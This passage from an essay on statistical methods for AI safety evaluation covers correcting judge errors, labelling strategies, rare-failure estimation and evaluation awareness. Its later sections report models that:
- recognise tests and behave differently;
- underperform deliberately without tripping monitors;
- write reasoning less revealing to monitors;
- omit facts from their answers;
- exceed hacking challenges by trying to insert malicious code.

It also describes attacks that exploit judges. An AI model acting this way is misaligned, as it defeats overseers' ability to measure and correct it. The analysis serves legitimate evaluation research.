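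In a related approach, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few expert labels with many verdicts from a judge to estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates, either overall or separately for different kinds of prompt.

Survey researchers also have a method for adding up the random error from every stage of a survey, known as total survey error. Messing adapts it to AI under the name *total evaluation error*. A safety score can depend on which prompts the evaluator includes, how the judge's instructions are worded and which judge marks the replies. In simplified form,

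variance of the score = σ²(items)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(judges)/M + interactions

where N, V and M are the numbers of items, wordings and judges. The usual standard error covers only the first term. Adding items shrinks that term but leaves the others alone, so the interval narrows around whatever result the chosen judge happens to give.

Suppose the limited number of items contributes a standard error of 0.5 points, and judges' overall scores typically lie 3 points from their average. An evaluator using one judge would report a standard error of 0.5 when the real one is about 3. Averaging three judges would reduce the real error to 1.8, while adding items with only one judge could not reduce it below 3.

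In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. On Chatbot Arena, the usual 95% intervals contained the average result across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 matches. For AILuminate, Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full set of five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

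MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded this work. Messing acknowledges that the method measures whether judges agree, not whether they are right. If all three judges mistake a politely worded harmful answer for a refusal, the corrected interval will be narrow and wrong. Total evaluation error can therefore supplement trusted labels but not replace them.

### Failures rarer than the judge's mistakes

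Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 1.1% of all replies, eleven times the true rate of harmful ones.

The Rogan-Gladen formula turns 1.1% back into 0.1%, but only if the evaluator knows the specificity almost exactly. An evaluator who believed it was 99.1% would get a corrected rate of 0.2%, and one who believed it was 98.9% would get a rate slightly below zero. Estimating the specificity with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 harmless replies with trusted labels (0.99 × 0.01/0.001²). Even then, the standard error of the corrected rate is about as large as the rate itself.

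With that many labels, the evaluator could simply have counted the harmful replies. The table assumes 10,000 trusted labels and an unlimited number of verdicts:

| Method | Standard error when the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.11 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.10 points |
| Random expert labels alone | 0.032 points |
| PPI++ | 0.030 points |
| Expert labels concentrated on flagged replies | 0.013 points |

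Prediction-powered inference is still unbiased here, but by Chen and colleagues' variance formula it needs ten times as many labels to reach the same precision as simply counting the harmful replies in the labelled sample. This is because false alarms are ten times as common as harmful replies, so the judge's errors have about ten times the variance of the true labels. PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge's verdicts a weight of only 0.08, and the millions of verdicts then add about as much precision as 800 extra labels would.

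Using a model as a judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed, even when failures are common. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions and worked out how many human labels the Rogan-Gladen correction would need. It needed fewer than an estimate from human labels alone in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none of the pairings on a benchmark with images. One model judged 84% of another's answers correctly, but using it as a judge would have required four times as many human labels as ignoring it.

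### Choosing which replies people read

The judge is more useful for deciding which replies experts should label. An evaluator can divide the replies into those the judge flagged and those it didn't, have experts label a random sample of each group, and weight the two results by each group's share of all replies. Gordon and colleagues did something similar when they hand-labelled extra pixels where their deforestation model's predictions were uncertain.

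*Neyman allocation* gives the most precise estimate by labelling each group in proportion to its share of the replies multiplied by the standard deviation within it. In the example, 1.1% of replies are flagged, and 8.3% of those are harmful, compared with about 0.01% of the unflagged ones. About 2,300 of the 10,000 labels therefore go to flagged replies and 7,700 to the rest. Random labelling would need about 60,000 labels to be as precise.

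The harmful replies that the judge missed remain a problem. Only one unflagged reply in 9,900 is harmful, so there is a nearly even chance that the 7,700 labels will include none. In that case, up to 0.04% of unflagged replies could still be harmful at 95% confidence, and the overall rate could be as high as 0.13%, which may be good enough. But an evaluator who labeled only 500 unflagged replies and found none harmful could not rule out an overall rate of nearly 0.7%, seven times the true rate.

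Evaluators are therefore tempted to skip the replies that an automatic judge hasn't flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels for 6,642 flagged responses from four open-weight models to harmful requests, some of which were disguised by one of several attack methods. It left out unflagged responses because annotators would have spent the budget confirming refusals.

They then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flags that people confirmed. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful replies the judge missed. In the example above, the corrected rate would be 0.09%, close to the truth. If the judge caught only 30% of harmful replies, the corrected rate would be 0.03%, and no one could tell from the labels that it was too low. Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*, which arises when only patients who screen positive get the definitive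 test.

Selecting flagged responses also affects the paper's main finding, that four other safety judges did little better than chance. One judge had already flagged every response in the test, rightly or wrongly, so the test left out the plain refusals that most judges recognise easily. The finding shows that judges are poor at telling another judge's correct flags from its mistaken ones, but it is weak evidence about their accuracy across all responses.

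Choi and colleagues tested stratified auditing on AI answers, grouping them by the tested model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points when each group received labels in proportion to its size. When every group received the same number, the error rose to 4.6 points, worse than the roughly 2.8 points a simple random sample would have given. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 19% of these questions, and the labels came from an answer key, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when failures are rare or when fallible experts supply the labels.

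Finding failures is also a different task from estimating how common they are. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses a few early runs to rank the prompts that deserve more testing. This can uncover more failures for the same money, but the evaluator can't estimate the overall failure rate from those prompts without knowing how likely each one was to be chosen and weighting the results accordingly.

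### Making rare failures common

Perfect labels are not enough to measure very rare failures, because the evaluator has to generate the failures first. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of labelled runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Ordinary sampling cannot measure probabilities this low, but a model with enough users will eventually produce such failures.

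One solution is to sample from a version of the model that misbehaves more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering the model's internal activity. It then weights each output by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. If 20% of the altered model's outputs are harmful, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the original's harmful rate is 0.02%. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Surveys apply the same principle when they visit extra households in a small region and then give each one less weight.

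ALE works by extrapolation instead. It exaggerates the difference that fine-tuning made to a model, in the direction that makes failures more common, and measures the failure rate at several strengths. Suppose the rate is 10% at four times the normal strength, 1% at three times and 0.1% at two. Each step divides it by ten, so the rate at normal strength should be 0.01%. This estimate depends on the trend continuing down to normal strength, where nobody can check it, and the paper attributes its first successful prediction partly to luck.

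Neither method removes the judge's errors. Suppose the judge falsely flags 1% of harmless outputs from both versions of the model. Most flags on the altered model's outputs are correct, because harmful outputs are common. But the weights reduce the share of harmful outputs to almost zero and raise the share of harmless ones, including those falsely flagged. The estimate is then about 1%, fifty times the true rate of 0.02%.

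*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) counts a story as toxic if a classifier scores it highly enough. The paper checks its estimates from 14,336 samples against the rate in more than a million ordinary samples, scored by the same classifier. Agreement between the two shows that the sampling works, but it cannot show whether the classifier identifies toxic stories correctly.

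Importance sampling could still make human labelling affordable. Experts labelling 1,000 outputs from the altered model would find about 200 harmful ones, whereas 1,000 outputs from the original model would usually contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks* used an AI judge and lists the judge's errors as a limitation. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have.

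### Judges that treat models differently

Developers often argue that a judge's errors matter less when comparing models, because the same judge scores every model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, relies partly on this idea and scores each system against a fixed reference. Its group of judges misses 16.4% of harmful responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones as harmful. Its developers accepted many false alarms to keep misses low.

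With these error rates, a system that responds harmfully to 1% of the prompts would score 38%, and one that responds harmfully to 10% would score 42%. The scores would rank the systems correctly, and the evaluator could correct the gap between them. But if the judges' false-alarm rate were 5 points higher for the safer system, that system would appear slightly worse. The benchmark's developers warn that the errors may vary between systems and so may not cancel.

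There is some evidence that judges' error rates vary between models and between attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The paper also suggests that attacks using strings of nonsense characters may seem more successful than they are, because they produce garbled replies that judges misread.

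The closest survey problem is that of a family understating its consumption to stay in an aid programme. Economists collect trusted labels from both participants and non-participants and measure the error in each group. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* did the equivalent for six AI models, using questions about 180 nonexistent films, cities and scientists. After its first answer, each model received either a neutral request to reconsider or an expression of confidence in its knowledge. An automatic scorer then recorded whether the model made an unsupported claim.

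In the scorer's labels, expressing confidence raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points. In a separate rater's labels for the same 300 matched pairs of responses, the increase was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer had seemed excellent overall in a smaller sample covering six kinds of prompt, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.916. But it falsely flagged 2.6% of acceptable responses to one kind of prompt and 33.3% to another. These percentages come from a few dozen responses each, so chance could explain much of the difference.

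The paper also corrected a similar comparison using separate error rates for each prompt, each estimated from 48 labels. The difference was 11.3 points using the scorer and 7.0 using the rater. After correction, it was 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the matched pairs directly was far more informative than using labels to estimate the scorer's error rates. However, the raters were also AI models, so the study can test whether the comparison holds with a different rater but not whether it is correct.

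*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports simulations in which reusing one model's error rates for the other failed, as it had on the biology questions. When the judge's λ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shortcut made the comparison worse than making no correction.

The risk is greatest when a judge relies on evidence that some models provide less of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had previously given its models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both models redo that turn, with another AI simulating the tools. A monitor then read the models' written reasoning and looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting someone's data without permission. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

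Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but differences in the monitor's accuracy between the two models are harder to rule out. A false alarm on one task in 1,600 would account for all 34 of Astra's flags. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, and raised no false alarms, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. OpenAI found this difference in reasoning mainly in tests that pushed the models to evade monitoring, so it may be much smaller on ordinary coding tasks. Fairly few random trusted labels for each model would settle the question of false alarms, but finding the misses would take tens of thousands.

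### When the system learns the judge's weaknesses

A judge's error rates can also change because someone optimises against the judge. In the closest parallel from economics, Brazilian landowners switched to clearings too small for the government's satellites to detect. Proctor and colleagues measured the resulting bias with a finer map that the landowners were not trying to evade.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes two AI attacks that can exploit a judge in this way, though neither was designed to. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, independently each time. Against a model that never gives a harmful answer, the attack would still have a 63% chance of appearing to succeed within 1,000 attempts, and would almost certainly appear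 to succeed within 10,000. The other attack uses the judge's verdicts to search for a better prompt, so the search can favor prompts whose responses the judge mistakes for harmful.

Training can produce the opposite error. If a developer rewards a model for replies that a safety judge approves, the model may learn whatever wins approval. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which starting a reply with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A model that learned to apologise before giving dangerous instructions would get a better safety score without becoming safer.

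Prediction-powered inference still works after such training if the trusted labels come from the trained model's replies, but the Rogan-Gladen correction fails if it uses error rates from before the training. An evaluator can also keep one judge out of training and check whether its verdicts start to diverge from those of the judge used in training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its test material. It built two of Astra's alignment tests after training had finished, and half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model it had not used to generate training data.

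### Models that recognise a test

All of these corrections estimate how the model behaved in the test. If it behaves differently elsewhere, even an exact estimate can be misleading about its behavior there.

AI models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment. A year later, the research organisation Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports that Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41% of Apollo's samples at high reasoning effort and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

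Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 40% of tests. It will then misbehave in 0.6% of test runs. Experts who read every transcript and made no mistakes would find a rate of 0.6%, and prediction-powered inference would correct a faulty judge's estimate to the same figure. Even correct labels cannot recover the 1%, because the transcripts come from tests, some of which the model recognises, rather than from ordinary use.

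Leaving out the runs in which the model voiced suspicion would correct the estimate only if the model always voiced its suspicion and the tests it recognised were no more tempting than the others. The second condition is doubtful. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that clear cases of awareness appeared mainly in unusual situations, such as the most extreme scenarios. Removing those runs would leave a milder set of tests.

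The count of such remarks is an imperfect measure. Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

The bias can also go the other way if a model misbehaves because it thinks its environment isn't real. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated network. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the challenge, in some cases trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The institute could not yet tell how much this influenced Astra's actions. When explicitly banned from using the internet, Astra went beyond the challenge in only 2 of 500 runs.

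Survey researchers call a change in behaviour caused by observation a *Hawthorne effect*. One way to measure it is to vary the observation at random. In Tanzania, Beegle and colleagues randomly assigned households keeping a diary to receive either frequent visits or only a few. The two groups recorded similar amounts, so closer supervision made little difference there. Another way to measure the effect is to use records that people create in ordinary life, such as phone data.

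OpenAI's coding comparison resembles the use of ordinary records, since it starts from real conversations, but it only partly hid the test from the models. Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the mixture of models that had handled the original tasks. When a judge compared a replayed run by Astra with the original, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

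OpenAI then looked only at tasks where neither model voiced awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so voiced awareness does not explain its advantage over Sol, though unvoiced awareness might. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looks for unvoiced awareness in its model's internal activity and studies what happens when researchers suppress it. If researchers suppressed it in a random half of the runs, the difference between the halves would estimate the effect of recognising a test, much as the Tanzanian visits did for supervision. But the suppression would have to leave everything else about the model unchanged, which researchers cannot simply assume.

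Evidence can also come from tests designed for another purpose. Anthropic had assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". It raised that assessment to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, which mainly test hacking skill.

### Behaviour that nobody can label

Evaluators may be unable to get a trusted label for some behaviour, because a transcript may not show why the model did something. OpenAI notes that when a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the skill or underperformed on purpose. The evaluator then has no value to use for Y in any of the correction formulas.

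Economists have a similar problem with household consumption, since nobody knows what the Tanzanian families really ate. One solution is to create data in which the truth is known, as Corral and colleagues did with their Mexican pseudo-census. AI evaluators have begun to do this too. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) plants errors in correct records of 162 clinical tasks and checks whether judges can tell the faulty version from the original. It counts misses of the most dangerous errors separately, which makes sense because a judge can be accurate overall and still miss the few errors that could kill a patient.

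Evaluators can plant as many known errors as they need, which avoids a long search for missed failures among harmless cases. But this measures the judge's sensitivity only to planted errors. If a model's own errors are subtler, the judge will catch fewer of them, and a correction based on the planted errors will underestimate the failure rate. Planted errors also don't show how common real ones are.

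OpenAI uses the same idea to test honesty. In one evaluation, it gives a model a task that needs a web search but no working search tool, then checks whether the model discloses this in its final answer. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. The evaluator knows that no search took place, so the label is reliable evidence that the answer left out something important, but it doesn't establish whether the model meant to deceive.

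Researchers can obtain known cases of intent by instructing a model to deceive. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform strategically, Astra seemed able to do so without alerting the monitors meant to catch it. This is good evidence that the monitors can miss deliberate underperformance. If they had caught every case, that would have been weaker evidence of safety, because a model that deceived without instructions might leave different traces. There is also little real evidence to calibrate on. OpenAI's monitor has assigned the most serious category, misbehaviour as part of a broader plan, only by mistake or in artificial tests, so nobody can estimate how many real plans it would catch.

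The other solution is to report a range. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, described earlier, does this for labels from language models, and Choi and colleagues derive similar bounds for partly checked answers. Suppose a panel examines 1,000 random runs, finds 20 deceptive and 930 honest, and cannot decide about 50. Ignoring sampling error, the deception rate is between 2% and 7%. That range is enough for a developer who would withhold a model at a rate of 1%, but not for one whose limit is 5%. Labelling another 10,000 runs would not help the second developer unless the panel also had a better way to decide the doubtful ones.
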